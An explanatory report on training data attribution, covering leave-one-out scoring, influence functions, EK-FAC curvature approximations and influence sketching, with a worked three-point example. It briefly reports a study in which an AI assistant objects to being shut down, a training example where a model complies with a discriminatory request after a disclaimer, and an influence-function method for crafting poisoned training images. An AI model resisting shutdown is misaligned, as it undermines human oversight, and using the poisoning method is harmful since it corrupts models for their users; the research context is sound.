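# Training data attribution and its conflict with federated and differentially private training

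## Which training examples produced this prediction?

Training data attribution scores training examples by how much each one contributed to a machine-learning model's prediction, or to the model's error on it. Statisticians were already asking a version of this question in the 1970s, when they studied how far a single outlier could move a fitted line. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, show a case where one outlier turns the line almost at a right angle. Neural networks revived the question, because nobody can tell from their parameters what came from which example. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) traces the current surge of work to *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017). The field has no settled name, and "influence analysis", "data valuation" and "data attribution"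 all mean roughly the same thing. This report uses "attribution" for short.

### Parameters, loss and training

A model is a formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. A large language model has billions of them, but a model with one is enough to show most of what matters here. The model y = θx predicts an answer y by multiplying an input x by a single parameter θ (theta). It learns from three training examples, each an input paired with its correct answer: z1 = (1, 1), z2 = (2, 2) and z3 = (1, 4). The first two lie on the line y = x, and the third looks like a typing error. The test example, whose prediction we want to explain, is (1, 1).

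The loss measures how wrong the model is on an example. Here it is ½(y − θx)², which is zero when the prediction is exact and grows with the square of the error. Training is the search for parameters that minimize the average loss over the training examples.

The training program for a neural network does this search by gradient descent. The gradient is the direction and rate at which the loss changes as the parameters change. For one example in the toy model, it is −x(y − θx). At θ = 0 the three gradients are −1, −4 and −4, with an average of −3. The average is negative, so raising θ will lower the loss. The program therefore increases θ by the size of the average gradient times a chosen number, the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.25, the first step takes θ to 0.75, the next to 1.125 and the next to 1.3125, each step halving the distance to 1.5. At θ = 1.5 the gradients are 0.5,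 2 and −2.5, which add up to zero, so θ stops changing.

Real training differs from the toy model mostly in scale. Each step uses a small batch of examples, usually in random order, and there are a great many steps. Developers save copies of the parameters, called checkpoints, during training. In the toy model, 0.75 and 1.125 could be two checkpoints. Some attribution methods need checkpoints, which outsiders seldom get. The Allen Institute for AI is an exception. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released every intermediate checkpoint of their language models together with the training data. This is probably one reason attribution experiments use Olmo models so often.

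The trained toy model predicts 1.5 for the test example. The right answer is 1, so the test loss is ½(0.5)² = 0.125. We want to know which training examples caused this error.

### The leave-one-out effect

The simplest way to find out is to remove one training example, train again, and see what happens to the prediction. Koh and Liang start from the same thought experiment, in which one example had never been in the training set. The leave-one-out effect of a training example puts the outcome in numbers:

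effect of zᵢ = (test loss after training without zᵢ) − (test loss after training on everything)

A positive effect means the example was helping, since removing it raises the loss, and a negative effect means it was doing harm. The toy model doesn't need gradient descent, because its best θ is the sum of x·y over the training examples divided by the sum of x². On the full data that is 9/6 = 1.5.

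| Removed example | θ after retraining | Test loss | Leave-one-out effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1.5 | 0.125 | |
| z1 = (1, 1) | 1.6 | 0.180 | +0.055 |
| z2 = (2, 2) | 2.5 | 1.125 | +1.0 |
| z3 = (1, 4) | 1.0 | 0 | −0.125 |

The suspicious z3 is indeed harmful, and without it the model gets the test example exactly right. Removing z1 has little effect, even though z1 is identical to the test example. Removing z2, which has a different input and a different answer, has an effect eighteen times as large, because z2 was offsetting z3's upward effect on θ. Without z2, the model is fitted only to z1 and z3, which share an input of 1 but have different answers, so it predicts 2.5, halfway between them.

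The definition has awkward consequences even in this small example. If the training set held two copies of z2, θ would be 1.3, and removing one copy would bring it back to 1.5, raising the test loss by only 0.08. Each copy scores low because the other is still in the training set, even though the data point is as useful as before. Scores for single examples can also understate the effect of removing a group. Removing both z1 and z2 from the original set moves θ to 4 and raises the test loss by 4.375, about four times the sum of their separate effects. Hammoudeh and Lowd report the same pattern in real models, where related examples often have a joint effect much larger than the sum of the individual ones. A low leave-one-out score therefore shows that removing that one example has little effect, not that this kind of data was unimportant.

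Scoring all n training examples is also expensive because it takes n + 1 trainings (four for the toy model). Ettinger and colleagues put the training of their 32-billion-parameter model, Olmo 3, at about 56 days on 1,024 H100 processors, or $2.75 million at $2 per processor-hour. In *OLMoTrace*, Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) counted about 3.2 billion documents in the training set of OLMo 2, an earlier model of the same size. At the Olmo 3 price, retraining once per document for a corpus of that size would cost nearly nine quadrillion dollars.

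One retraining per example is usually not enough, because two trainings on the same data in a different random order produce somewhat different models, and that difference can hide the effect of removing one document. Averaging over repeated trainings reduces this noise. According to Hammoudeh and Lowd, estimating one example's effect to within a standard deviation of σ takes on the order of 1/σ² trainings, so halving the error requires four times as many.

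Leave-one-out scoring of a whole training set takes too much computation to be practical, even for small models (*Concept Influence*, 2026), but researchers do measure the effect for a sample of examples. For *dattri-LLM* (2026), a software library for attribution, the developers picked 50 training sequences at random, replayed the training without each one in turn, and recorded how the loss changed on 64 held-out sequences. They did this for three language models, the largest with 7 billion parameters. Other researchers remove examples in groups. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026), they removed the 20, 50 or 100 examples that their method ranked highest for each of four test samples and retrained from scratch.

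Retraining is now used mostly to check other attribution methods. Practical methods estimate the effect of an example from gradients, without retraining, and their developers usually justify them by showing that the estimates agree with retraining in the few cases where retraining was feasible. These estimates now take much less computation. In mid-2024, Cheng, Bae and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution (TDA)*, expected efficient and accurate attribution on the largest models to take another two to five years. By January 2026, Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *LoRIF*, were running attribution on a 70-billion-parameter model, though only over 3.8 million fine-tuning examples and not over the far larger body of pretraining text.

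### Three questions that sound similar

Many explanations of a prediction take the finished model as given. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) compares two such approaches with training data attribution. One scores parts of the input, for instance by greying out patches of a photograph and measuring how the prediction changes. The other scores internal parts of the model, such as single neurons or small circuits of them. Applied to the toy prediction, both would show that the input was 1 and the parameter was 1.5, but not why the parameter isn't 1. Zhang and colleagues argue that the three kinds of attribution share most of their techniques and differ mainly in what they score, which seems right as far as the mathematics goes. In practice, however, scoring training examples requires some access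 to the training data, or at least to quantities computed from it, whereas scoring the pixels of a photograph requires only the photograph and the model.

Another approach is to search the training text for matches. OLMoTrace, a system by Liu and colleagues, takes a language model's answer, finds long, distinctive word sequences in it that also occur verbatim in the training data, and returns the documents that contain them. It can search 4.6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in about four and a half seconds because its index lists every position in the corpus in alphabetical order of the text that follows, so a lookup works much as in a dictionary. Liu and colleagues warn against reading the matching documents as causes of the answer. In the toy model, for instance, a search for the test example would return z1, the exact match with the tiny effect, and miss z2.

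The gap appears in large models too. Li and colleagues compared a method that retrieves training examples by the similarity of their internal representations with LoGRA, an older method that uses gradients. A language model judge rated the top example from each method for relevance to the query on a scale of 1 to 5, and similarity search scored higher, at 2.83 against 2.49. The researchers then trained the model for one more step on the retrieved examples and measured how much this raised the probability of the text in question. The gradient method did better on this test, at 0.546 against 0.144. One extra step at the end of training is only a proxy for removing an example from the start, so these results don't settle which method comes closer to the leave-one-out effect. They do show that examples that look more relevant can have less effect on the model's output.

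*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model is asked to translate a few English sentences about playing frisbee with a dog into Chinese. One of the training passages that a gradient-based method identified as influential is about a pop singer's career. It mentions neither dogs nor frisbee, but it alternates English sentences with Chinese ones, and presumably this format made it influential.

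Finally, membership inference is the attempt to guess whether a particular record was in the training set. *AttenMIA* (2026) defines its target as a variable that is 1 if the training set contained the record and 0 if not. The correct answer is therefore 1 for each of z1, z2 and z3, even though one of them helped a great deal and another did damage. According to *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025), the method that started this line of research, by Shokri and colleagues, trains imitations of the target model with and without the record and compares their outputs. This resembles leave-one-out retraining, but the attacker is using a model to learn what was in the training data, whereas someone doing attribution typically has the data already and wants to know how they affected the model.

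Such attacks work less well on large language models, which see each text only a few times among a huge number of others. Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, got one of the strongest known attacks to work on models of up to a billion parameters. In practical settings, though, its AUC, which is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect detection, stayed below 0.7.

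### What people want the scores for

The oldest use of attribution is finding bad data. An example with a large negative effect on many test examples is worth checking because it is often mislabeled, as z3 was. Koh and Liang used their scores to find errors in datasets and debug models. They also used the method to craft training images that look unaltered to a person but flip a network's predictions on test images. When an attacker has planted poisoned examples to control a particular prediction, defenders naturally want to know which training examples that prediction depends on.

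Attribution could also help data buyers estimate what a vendor's records are worth to a model. Cheng and colleagues discuss royalties for the people and companies whose work a model learned from, and better tools for outside auditors of training data. They doubted that much of this would happen soon. They saw the main bottleneck as AI companies' unwillingness to show anyone their training data, both for competitive and legal reasons and because the data contain private material. They suggested that companies might get around this by opening only certain training examples to attribution, or by naming an example's source without showing its text.

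Researchers also use attribution to study where a model's behaviour comes from. Li and colleagues searched OLMo-3-7B's training data for examples that two gradient-based methods both ranked first for many different queries and that similarity search missed. In one, a user asks for a discriminatory monologue, supposedly to document a fictional future. The answer weighs the safety problem, adds a disclaimer, and then gives the monologue anyway. The queries that led to this example looked unrelated to it. One was about the psychological effects of verbal abuse and another about a consumer-protection case. The researchers suggest as a plausible explanation that the model had learned a general habit of voicing concern and then complying. If so, a keyword search of the training data would not have found the fault. Replacing the answer with a refusal, retraining the model and repeating the queries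 would test their explanation.

### The conflict with private training

All of these uses assume that somebody can examine and score every training example. Two techniques for protecting data may prevent this. Federated learning trains one shared model on data that stay with their holders, who send only model updates. Differential privacy guarantees that adding or removing one example barely changes the distribution of a procedure's outputs. The leave-one-out effect, which attribution is meant to measure, is roughly the quantity that differential privacy keeps small. These conflicts are the basis for the claim that attribution is impossible for models trained in these ways.

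The claim that attribution conflicts with federated and differentially private training conflates three obstacles. In federated training, no party holds all the data, so none can compute the usual attribution scores alone. Differential privacy limits how much any single example can affect the model, which may leave little for a score to measure. The scores also leak private information, because telling a stranger that a patient's record drove a prediction reveals that the record was in the training set. These obstacles can occur separately. A hospital that trains an ordinary model on its own records and machines has all the data in one place, and individual examples may matter a good deal, but it still has to consider who can see the scores.

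## How influence functions estimate the effect of removing an example

Influence functions estimate the leave-one-out effect without retraining. They use gradients and curvature at the trained model to estimate how the parameters would change if one example counted slightly more or less, and extrapolate from that small change to full removal.

### From outliers to neural networks

The idea comes from robust statistics, the study of estimates that a few bad data points cannot ruin. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek, 2026) traces it to Frank Hampel's 1974 work and to the regression diagnostics that Dennis Cook and Sanford Weisberg published in 1980. Hampel's influence function describes how far an estimate shifts when a tiny amount of data is added at a given value. For example, an outlier shifts the mean in proportion to its distance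 from the other values, but that distance hardly affects the median.

Cook and Weisberg wanted to know which data points a regression depended on. Their datasets were tiny by today's standards. Koh and Liang mention one with 24 examples and 10 parameters, where computing exact answers takes very little computation. Koh and Liang's contribution in 2017 was largely computational. They showed how to estimate influence for models with far too many parameters for the textbook formula, and they checked whether the estimate was still meaningful for a neural network.

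### The derivation

R(θ) is the average loss over the n training examples, and the parameters θ̂ minimize it. If one training example z gets a little extra weight w, training instead minimizes R(θ) + w·L(z, θ), where L is the loss on a single example.

At θ̂ the gradient of R is zero, since θ̂ is the minimum. The extra weight adds w∇L(z) to the gradient (∇ is the symbol for a gradient), so θ̂ is no longer the best place to be. Moving the parameters by a small amount Δ changes the gradient of R by about HΔ. Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. The new minimum lies where the two contributions cancel:

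HΔ + w∇L(z) = 0, and therefore Δ = −w H⁻¹∇L(z)

This update is called a Newton step. It replaces the loss with a quadratic that has the same slope and curvature at θ̂, then moves to the quadratic's minimum. The estimate becomes exact only as w shrinks to zero.

The chain rule turns the change in the parameters into a change in the test loss, by multiplying it by the test example's own gradient. Per unit of extra weight, this gives

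influence of z on the test loss = −∇L(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The small ᵀ means that the two lists of numbers on either side are multiplied entry by entry and added up.

Removal is a special case. In an average over n examples each one has a weight of 1/n, so an extra weight of −1/n cancels an example completely. The remaining examples still have weights of 1/n and not 1/(n − 1), but this only rescales the loss and leaves its minimum where it was. Setting w = −1/n gives

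estimated leave-one-out effect = (1/n) ∇L(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The minus signs cancel, so a positive number again means the example was helpful. Sign conventions vary between papers because some report the effect of adding weight to an example, and others track the probability of an answer instead of the loss.

### The three-point example again

In the toy model, the second derivative of each example's loss is x², which is 1, 4 and 1 for the three examples. Their average is H = 2. The test gradient at θ = 1.5 is 0.5, and the three training gradients are 0.5, 2 and −2.5. The estimate for z1 is therefore 0.5 × ½ × 0.5 ÷ 3, or about 0.042.

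| Removed example | Estimated θ | Exact θ | Estimated effect | Exact effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z1 = (1, 1) | 1.583 | 1.6 | +0.042 | +0.055 |
| z2 = (2, 2) | 1.833 | 2.5 | +0.167 | +1.0 |
| z3 = (1, 4) | 1.083 | 1.0 | −0.208 | −0.125 |

All three estimates have the right sign, and the one for z1 is close to the actual effect. The estimate for z2 is one sixth of the actual effect, so z3 appears to have the largest effect when z2 does.

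The estimate for z2 is too low mostly because z2 supplies most of the curvature. The formula divides by the curvature of the full dataset, but removing z2 removes its curvature too. The x² values add up to 6, of which z2 contributes 4. Dividing by the remaining 2 instead of 6 moves θ by 1.0 instead of 0.333, which would raise the estimate from 0.167 to 0.5. That is still only half of the true effect, because the formula treats the test loss as a straight line, although it gets steeper as θ moves away from 1. For z3, the straight line overestimates the effect. It predicts that the test loss will fall by 0.208, which is impossible because the loss starts at 0.125 and cannot go below zero.

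The estimate is more accurate on larger datasets. If the training set held a thousand copies of each of the three examples, one copy of z2 would supply 4 parts in 6,000 of the curvature, and the estimate for removing it would be within about 0.1% of the true effect. Removing a large group makes the estimate inaccurate again. Practitioners usually estimate a group's effect by adding up the scores of its individual examples, which Tailor and colleagues criticize for ignoring interactions between examples. The scores for z1 and z2 sum to 0.208, but the true effect of removing both is 4.375.

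### What each factor does

The training gradient measures how sensitive an example's loss is to small changes in the trained parameters. An example that the model fits perfectly has a gradient of zero, so its score is zero however much the model learned from it. Examples with a high loss tend to have large gradients, so outliers and errors often score high. The test gradient shows which parameter changes affect the prediction being studied.

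In a model with one parameter, the inverse Hessian only rescales all the scores by the same factor, so its role is harder to see. With many parameters, it scales each direction differently. Removing one example changes the parameters little in directions that many training examples constrain, where curvature is high. It can change them much more in directions that few examples constrain, where curvature is low.

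Koh and Liang tested the formula without these factors on a logistic regression (a simple linear classifier) trained to tell handwritten 1s from 7s. Leaving out the training loss made many examples look influential when they had almost no effect. Leaving out H⁻¹ made every training image with the test image's label look helpful and every other image look harmful, but many of the images that were actually harmful had the same label as the test image. One was a 7 drawn so differently from the test image that it made the model less sure the test image was a 7.

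In a more practical case, Koh and Liang trained a model to predict whether diabetic patients would return to hospital within 30 days, using about 20,000 patients and 127 features. They removed 20 of the 24 children under ten from the training data, leaving four, of whom three had been readmitted. The model then made wrong predictions for many children in the test set. Looking at the parameters didn't reveal why, since 14 other features had larger coefficients than the one marking a child. Influence scores for one of the misclassified children revealed the cause, because each of the four training children scored 30 to 40 times higher in magnitude than the next most influential patient. The inverse Hessian probably made these scores so large, since almost no other patients in the data constrained the parameter for being a child.

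### Applying H⁻¹ without building H

The Hessian H has one row and one column for every parameter, so a network with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries. Inverting it would take on the order of 10¹⁸ operations. Koh and Liang avoided this by never forming the matrix.

They relied on a trick that Barak Pearlmutter published in 1994 for multiplying H by a list of numbers v. The result, called a Hessian-vector product, is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move in the direction v. In the toy model, the average gradient is 0 at θ = 1.5 and 0.2 at θ = 1.6, so the rate is 2, which is the value of H. A program can compute this product for one example in about the time it takes to compute that example's gradient.

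The remaining task is to find H⁻¹∇L(test) using only products with H. Koh and Liang considered two algorithms. The method of conjugate gradients improves a guess in rounds, each of which requires one product with the full Hessian and so a pass through all the training data. An exact solution takes as many rounds as there are parameters, though far fewer usually give a good approximation. Stochastic estimation is faster on large datasets because each round uses the curvature of a single randomly chosen example. It rests on a series:

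H⁻¹v = v + (I − H)v + (I − H)²v + …

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves v unchanged. The series converges only if the curvature is small enough, so the loss may have to be scaled down first. Dividing the toy loss by four makes H = 0.5. Starting from v = 1, the running total is then 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on, approaching 2, which is indeed 1/0.5. Later papers call this algorithm LiSSA.

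Either way, the slowest computation happens once per test example, and its result is stored. The score for each training example is then the dot product of its gradient and that stored result. Reusing the result is a large part of the method's advantage over retraining, which starts over for each removed example.

In a neural network, the loss may curve downwards in some directions or be flat in others, and then H has no usable inverse. Koh and Liang fix this with damping, which adds a small constant λ (lambda) to the curvature in every direction. Damping also changes the estimates. In the toy model, a λ of 1 would raise the curvature from 2 to 3 and shrink every estimate by a third. In a larger model, damping shrinks the scores most in the flat directions, where a single example could otherwise have moved the parameters furthest.

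### Koh and Liang's experiments

Koh and Liang first compared their estimates with retraining on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They trained a logistic regression with 7,840 parameters on 55,000 images and chose a test image it misclassified. They then retrained the model without each of the 500 training images with the largest estimated effects, one at a time. The predicted and actual changes in test loss matched closely. Stochastic estimation did nearly as well as conjugate gradients, even though it sampled only 50,000 examples, fewer than the training set contained.

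Logistic regression is the best case, because its loss has a single minimum. The harder check used a small convolutional network, a type of network for images, with 2,616 parameters. It had not finished converging after 500,000 training steps, and its Hessian needed damping. For the 100 most influential images, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was still 0.86, where 1 would be perfect. The test was easier than it sounds, because the researchers looked only at images with large estimated effects and retrained for 30,000 steps from the trained parameters instead of starting from scratch.

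To test whether influence functions could help find wrong labels, they flipped the labels of a random 10% of 4,147 training emails for a spam detector. They then simulated a person who checks emails in a given order and corrects any wrong label. They ranked the emails by self-influence, an example's estimated influence on its own loss, which needs no test data. Checking emails in this order found the flipped labels sooner than checking them at random or starting with those that had the highest loss. In the toy model, self-influence is also highest for the suspicious z3, at 1.04, compared with 0.67 for z2 and 0.04 for z1. Exact retraining would have ranked z2 first, so the approximation finds the bad example here partly by luck.

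A different kind of evidence comes from an attack in which Koh and Liang used influence functions to cause errors in an image classifier. The classifier told dogs from fish, and only its last layer was trainable. Koh and Liang differentiated the influence formula with respect to the pixels of a training image to find the tiny changes that would most damage a chosen test prediction. For 57% of the 591 test images that the classifier had got right, altering one of the 1,800 training images and retraining was enough to flip the prediction. Altering two flipped 77%, and altering ten flipped all but one. The estimates must have been roughly right in direction for this to work. But training only the last layer is equivalent to logistic regression, so the attack provides little evidence about networks in which every layer learns.

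### How deep networks break the assumptions

The derivation assumes that the loss is strictly convex, meaning it curves upwards in every direction and has one minimum, and that training has reached that minimum. Deep networks meet neither condition. Many different sets of parameters fit the data about equally well, and developers usually stop training early to save computation or avoid overfitting.

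Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, measured how much each departure matters by deleting 20 random training examples one at a time, retraining from the original starting point, and splitting the gap between the estimate and the retrained model into five parts. Three parts accounted for most of the gap. Retraining from scratch can end at a different minimum from the one near the finished model. Damping holds the estimate close to the old parameters. When the original training stopped early, retraining can also change the model by training it for longer. The errors from the straight-line approximation and from solving for H⁻¹ inexactly were much smaller in most networks.

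The resulting errors can be large. When training examples were deleted at random, the correlation between the estimated changes in test loss and those from retraining was −0.55 for a plain fully connected network trained on MNIST and 0.09 for ResNet-20, a deeper image network. Random deletion is a harsh test because most examples have little effect to detect. Koh and Liang's correlation of 0.86 came from removing examples with large estimated effects.

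Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately approximate the proximal Bregman response function, rather than the effect of retraining without the example. This function describes the result of adjusting the finished model to do worse on the removed example, with a penalty for changing its other predictions or moving its parameters far. The influence estimates agreed with it well, at 0.98 for the fully connected network and 0.81 for ResNet-20. Bae and colleagues argue that this is good enough for finding mislabeled or influential examples, which seems reasonable because neither task needs an exact forecast of retraining. It is less satisfying for someone who wants to know how a model would have turned out if it had never been trained on their documents.

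### Influence functions for language models

Language models increased the computation needed for these estimates. Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, applied Koh and Liang's stochastic method to BERT, an early language model, with two thirds of its layers frozen. Scoring 10,000 training examples for a single test input took about ten minutes on one graphics card. The scores did identify examples that affected the model's predictions. When the researchers removed the 10% of examples that most supported a prediction and retrained the model, its confidence fell by an average of 6% in judging the sentiment of film reviews and 12% in judging whether one sentence follows from another. Removing a random 10% changed its confidence by less than 2% on either task.

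The breakthrough in scale came from Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, a study from Anthropic. Until then, by their account, the largest models in influence-function work had 300 million parameters. They went up to 52 billion by replacing the Hessian with an approximation that is easy to invert, called EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature). The construction has four steps:

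1. Keep the curvature that comes from the loss and drop the part that comes from the network's own bends. The resulting matrix, called the Gauss-Newton Hessian, never curves downwards, so a little damping is enough to make it invertible.
2. Treat each layer as independent of the others, which splits the matrix into one block per layer.
3. Within a layer, treat the incoming signals as independent of the gradients at the layer's output. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, and its block has a trillion entries. Under this assumption, two matrices of a million entries each can stand in for the block.
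4. Correct the scale. The two small matrices define a set of directions, and the program measures how large the gradients actually are along each of them.

Applying the inverse then takes little compute. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026) describes the method as rotating a layer's gradient into these directions, rescaling each component and rotating the result back. Researchers fit the approximation once per model and reuse it for every test example, whereas LiSSA has to start again each time and may need thousands of iterations.

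The fourth step matters a good deal. Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025), in *Better Hessians Matter*, compared the approximations on small networks trained on 1,617 images of digits. More accurate curvature consistently gave better influence scores, which wasn't obvious in advance because making one part of an approximate formula more exact doesn't necessarily improve the result. Most of the error came from the wrong scales that step 4 corrects. Whether the same holds for large language models is still a guess.

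Even when the curvature can be approximated efficiently, the training gradients remain a bottleneck, because computing one for every sequence in a pretraining corpus takes about as much compute as the pretraining itself. Grosse and colleagues compressed the gradients of many test queries and held them in memory together, so that they could compute each training gradient once and compare it with all the queries. In most of their experiments they searched at least 10 million sequences, a fraction of the corpus, and they scored only one type of layer, which contains most of the parameters.

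One query was a conversation in which an AI assistant objects to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential training sequences only shared words with the query, such as "continue" and "existing". For the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential sequence was a scene from a novel in which a ship's computer called Hal pleads with the crew to stay. Larger models generally showed more of these thematic connections. In a 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. The researchers concluded that the outputs they examined drew on many sequences rather than a memorized handful.

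They also found that a training sequence had influence only when the phrases related to the prompt came before the phrases related to the answer. Flipping the order reduced its influence almost to zero.

None of these findings was checked by retraining, because retraining such models would have taken too much compute. Grosse and colleagues instead compared their scores with the proximal Bregman response function, and only on smaller networks and the 810-million-parameter model. In those tests, EK-FAC did about as well as LiSSA, and both did better than comparing gradients without any curvature. These results support the calculation but don't show how well it predicts what a model trained on different data would do.

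### Retraining checks in 2026

Two studies of smaller models filled part of this gap in autumn 2026. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained five language models of 67 million parameters on about 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences. They then used EK-FAC to find the sentences that taught the models 15 points of grammar, such as preferring "noticed themselves" to "noticed herself" after a plural subject. They wanted to know which sentences help a model learn a construction without containing it, so they filtered out those that contained it. They removed the 60,000 highest-scoring remaining sentences, about 2.5% of the corpus, and retrained from scratch with the same starting parameters and data order.

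Removing the sentences selected by influence score lowered accuracy more than removing 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency. This held for all 15 points of grammar in all five models, with a median difference of about 12 percentage points. Removing the sentences selected for one point of grammar lowered accuracy on it by a median of 11.4 percentage points, but by only 0.3 on the others. Removing sentences selected by shared vocabulary lowered accuracy less. These results are probably the clearest evidence so far that influence scores can find training text that matters to a language model and that a keyword search would miss. However, the largest drops were on constructions that the models had never learned well, and the study tested large groups of sentences, not single ones.

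*dattri-LLM* did test single examples, in the replayed training runs described earlier. It compared each method's ranking of the 50 removed sequences with their ranking by actual effect, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. EK-FAC scored 0.66 on GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, 0.43 on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and 0.40 on the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3. Methods that follow the training run step by step mostly did better, reaching 0.85 on GPT-2 and 0.63 on OLMo-3. These were short runs, with 16 training steps on 512 sequences, and every replay began from the same pretrained model. The scores therefore apply to brief further training of a pretrained model, not to pretraining. With one run for each of three different models, it is hard to say whether size caused the decline in scores.

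*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) reports that EK-FAC picked poor examples for Pythia-2.8B, a 2.8-billion-parameter language model, and that repeating the computation with the same settings sometimes gave different results. However, the search covered only 400 training examples, which may not have included any relevant ones.

Computation is no longer the obstacle it was for BERT. *dattri-LLM* ran EK-FAC on a 110-billion-parameter model with four H200 processors, using random projection to shrink the gradients, and processed 5.6 training sequences per second. At that rate, searching 10 million sequences, as Grosse and colleagues did, would take about three weeks. The test at this size measured only speed and memory, so the accuracy of the scores is unknown.

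### What the method needs

An influence function takes the final model, the gradient of the test example, the gradient of each training example to be scored, and an estimate of curvature over all the training data. It needs no checkpoints or record of the order in which the model saw the examples, so the score cannot reflect when in training an example appeared. *Under the Influence* (2026), an evaluation on small GPT-2 models, leaves open whether influence functions are equally good at finding relevant examples from early and late in training.

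The gradients are the hardest requirement to meet. For a 7-billion-parameter model, a single uncompressed gradient takes up 28 gigabytes at the usual four bytes per number. Li and colleagues identify storing or recomputing these gradients as the bottleneck that remains even with EK-FAC. The curvature is an average over examples, so several data holders could in principle each compute part of it, but a training example's gradient normally has to come from someone who has both the example and the model.

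## Influence sketching and random projection

Random projection is the usual way to avoid storing or recomputing full gradients. It replaces a long list of numbers with a much shorter list of random combinations of them. In *Influence Sketching*, Wojnowicz, Cruz and colleagues (2016) used it at the security company Cylance to find the examples that most affected a malware classifier. Their method is a large-scale version of Cook's distance, a statistic from the 1970s.

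### Cook's distance

Cook's distance measures how much removing one example changes a linear regression. It is the sum of the squared changes in the model's predictions over the training set, apart from a constant that doesn't affect the ranking. In the toy model, removing z2 moves θ from 1.5 to 2.5, so the predictions for the inputs 1, 2 and 1 rise by 1, 2 and 1, and the squares of these changes add up to 6.

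Cook showed in 1977 how to compute this without refitting, from the example's residual and its leverage. The residual is the correct answer minus the prediction. The leverage, h, shows how unusual the example's inputs are, on a scale from 0 to 1:

h = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x

Here x holds the example's inputs, and X is the table of all the inputs, with one row per example. Leverage is highest for an example that lies far from the others in a direction in which the rest of the data vary little. In the toy model XᵀX is 1 + 4 + 1 = 6, so the leverages are 1/6, 4/6 and 1/6. Cook's distance combines the two quantities:

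Cook's distance = residual² × h / (1 − h)²

| Example | Residual | Leverage | Cook's distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| z1 = (1, 1) | −0.5 | 0.167 | 0.06 |
| z2 = (2, 2) | −1 | 0.667 | 6 |
| z3 = (1, 4) | 2.5 | 0.167 | 1.5 |

For linear regression these values are exact. Dividing by 1 − h corrects for the lost curvature that made the influence function underestimate z2's effect on θ by a factor of three. Wojnowicz and colleagues print the formula with 1 − h instead of (1 − h)², which gives 0.05, 2 and 1.25. The ranking is the same here, and the two versions nearly agree when leverage is small, as it is for most examples in a dataset of millions.

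Cook's distance involves no test example, so it shows which examples shape the fitted model as a whole, not which ones produced a particular prediction. It also has no sign, so z2 and z3 both score high even though z2 helps the toy test prediction and z3 harms it. The most similar influence score is self-influence, which in linear regression equals residual² × h, or Cook's distance without the correction.

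### From linear regression to a malware classifier

A malware classifier predicts a probability, usually with logistic regression, which is a type of generalized linear model. Software can fit these models by solving a series of weighted linear regressions. In logistic regression, each example's final weight is v = p(1 − p), where p is its predicted probability. In 1981, Daryl Pregibon used these weights to extend Cook's distance to logistic regression. He multiplied each example's inputs by √v, divided its residual by √v, and applied the linear formula. This is an approximation, because removing an example would also change the other examples' weights.

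Confident mistakes score high under this formula. If the model gives a file a 99% chance of being malicious and the label says it is clean, the squared residual after rescaling is 0.99² ÷ 0.0099 = 99. If the model gives the file a 50% chance, it is 1.

Leverage is the difficult part to compute. The Cylance dataset had 98,450 features per file, so the matrix had 9.7 billion entries and would take on the order of 10¹⁵ operations to invert. Refitting the model without each file in turn was even less realistic, because 2.3 million fits at roughly an hour each would take more than 260 years on one machine.

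### Why random combinations are enough

The inner product (or dot product) of the lists (1, 2) and (3, 1) is 1 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 5. Random projection gives each position a random sign and adds up each list using those signs. With two plus signs, the sums are 3 and 4, and their product is 12. With a plus and a minus, the sums are −1 and 2, and their product is −2. The average of the two products is 5, the correct inner product.

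A single random sum is therefore right on average but very noisy. Averaging k of them reduces the noise by a factor of √k. With k = 5,000, the typical error is around 1.4% of the product of the two lists' magnitudes, however many entries the lists have. William Johnson and Joram Lindenstrauss proved in 1984 that k only has to grow with the logarithm of the number of examples to roughly preserve the distances between all of them.

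Preserving inner products doesn't guarantee that leverage is preserved, because leverage involves an inverse matrix. Wojnowicz and colleagues rely mainly on the fact that leverages depend only on the data's column space, the set of all weighted sums of its columns. Random sums of the columns span nearly the same space, provided the data effectively vary in no more than k directions. Leverages always add up to the number of independent columns, which could be as high as 98,450 before the projection but is at most 5,000 afterwards. If the data vary in more than 5,000 directions, some leverage must be lost, probably that of files that are unusual only in minor ways.

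The algorithm has six steps:

1. Fit the regression and record each example's predicted probability p and weight v = p(1 − p).
2. Divide each residual by √v.
3. Multiply the data by a random matrix to reduce 98,450 columns to 5,000, then multiply each row by √v. The result is the "sketch".
4. Multiply the transposed sketch by the sketch and invert the resulting 5,000 × 5,000 matrix.
5. Compute each example's leverage from its row of the sketch and this inverse.
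6. Combine the rescaled residual and the leverage into a score.

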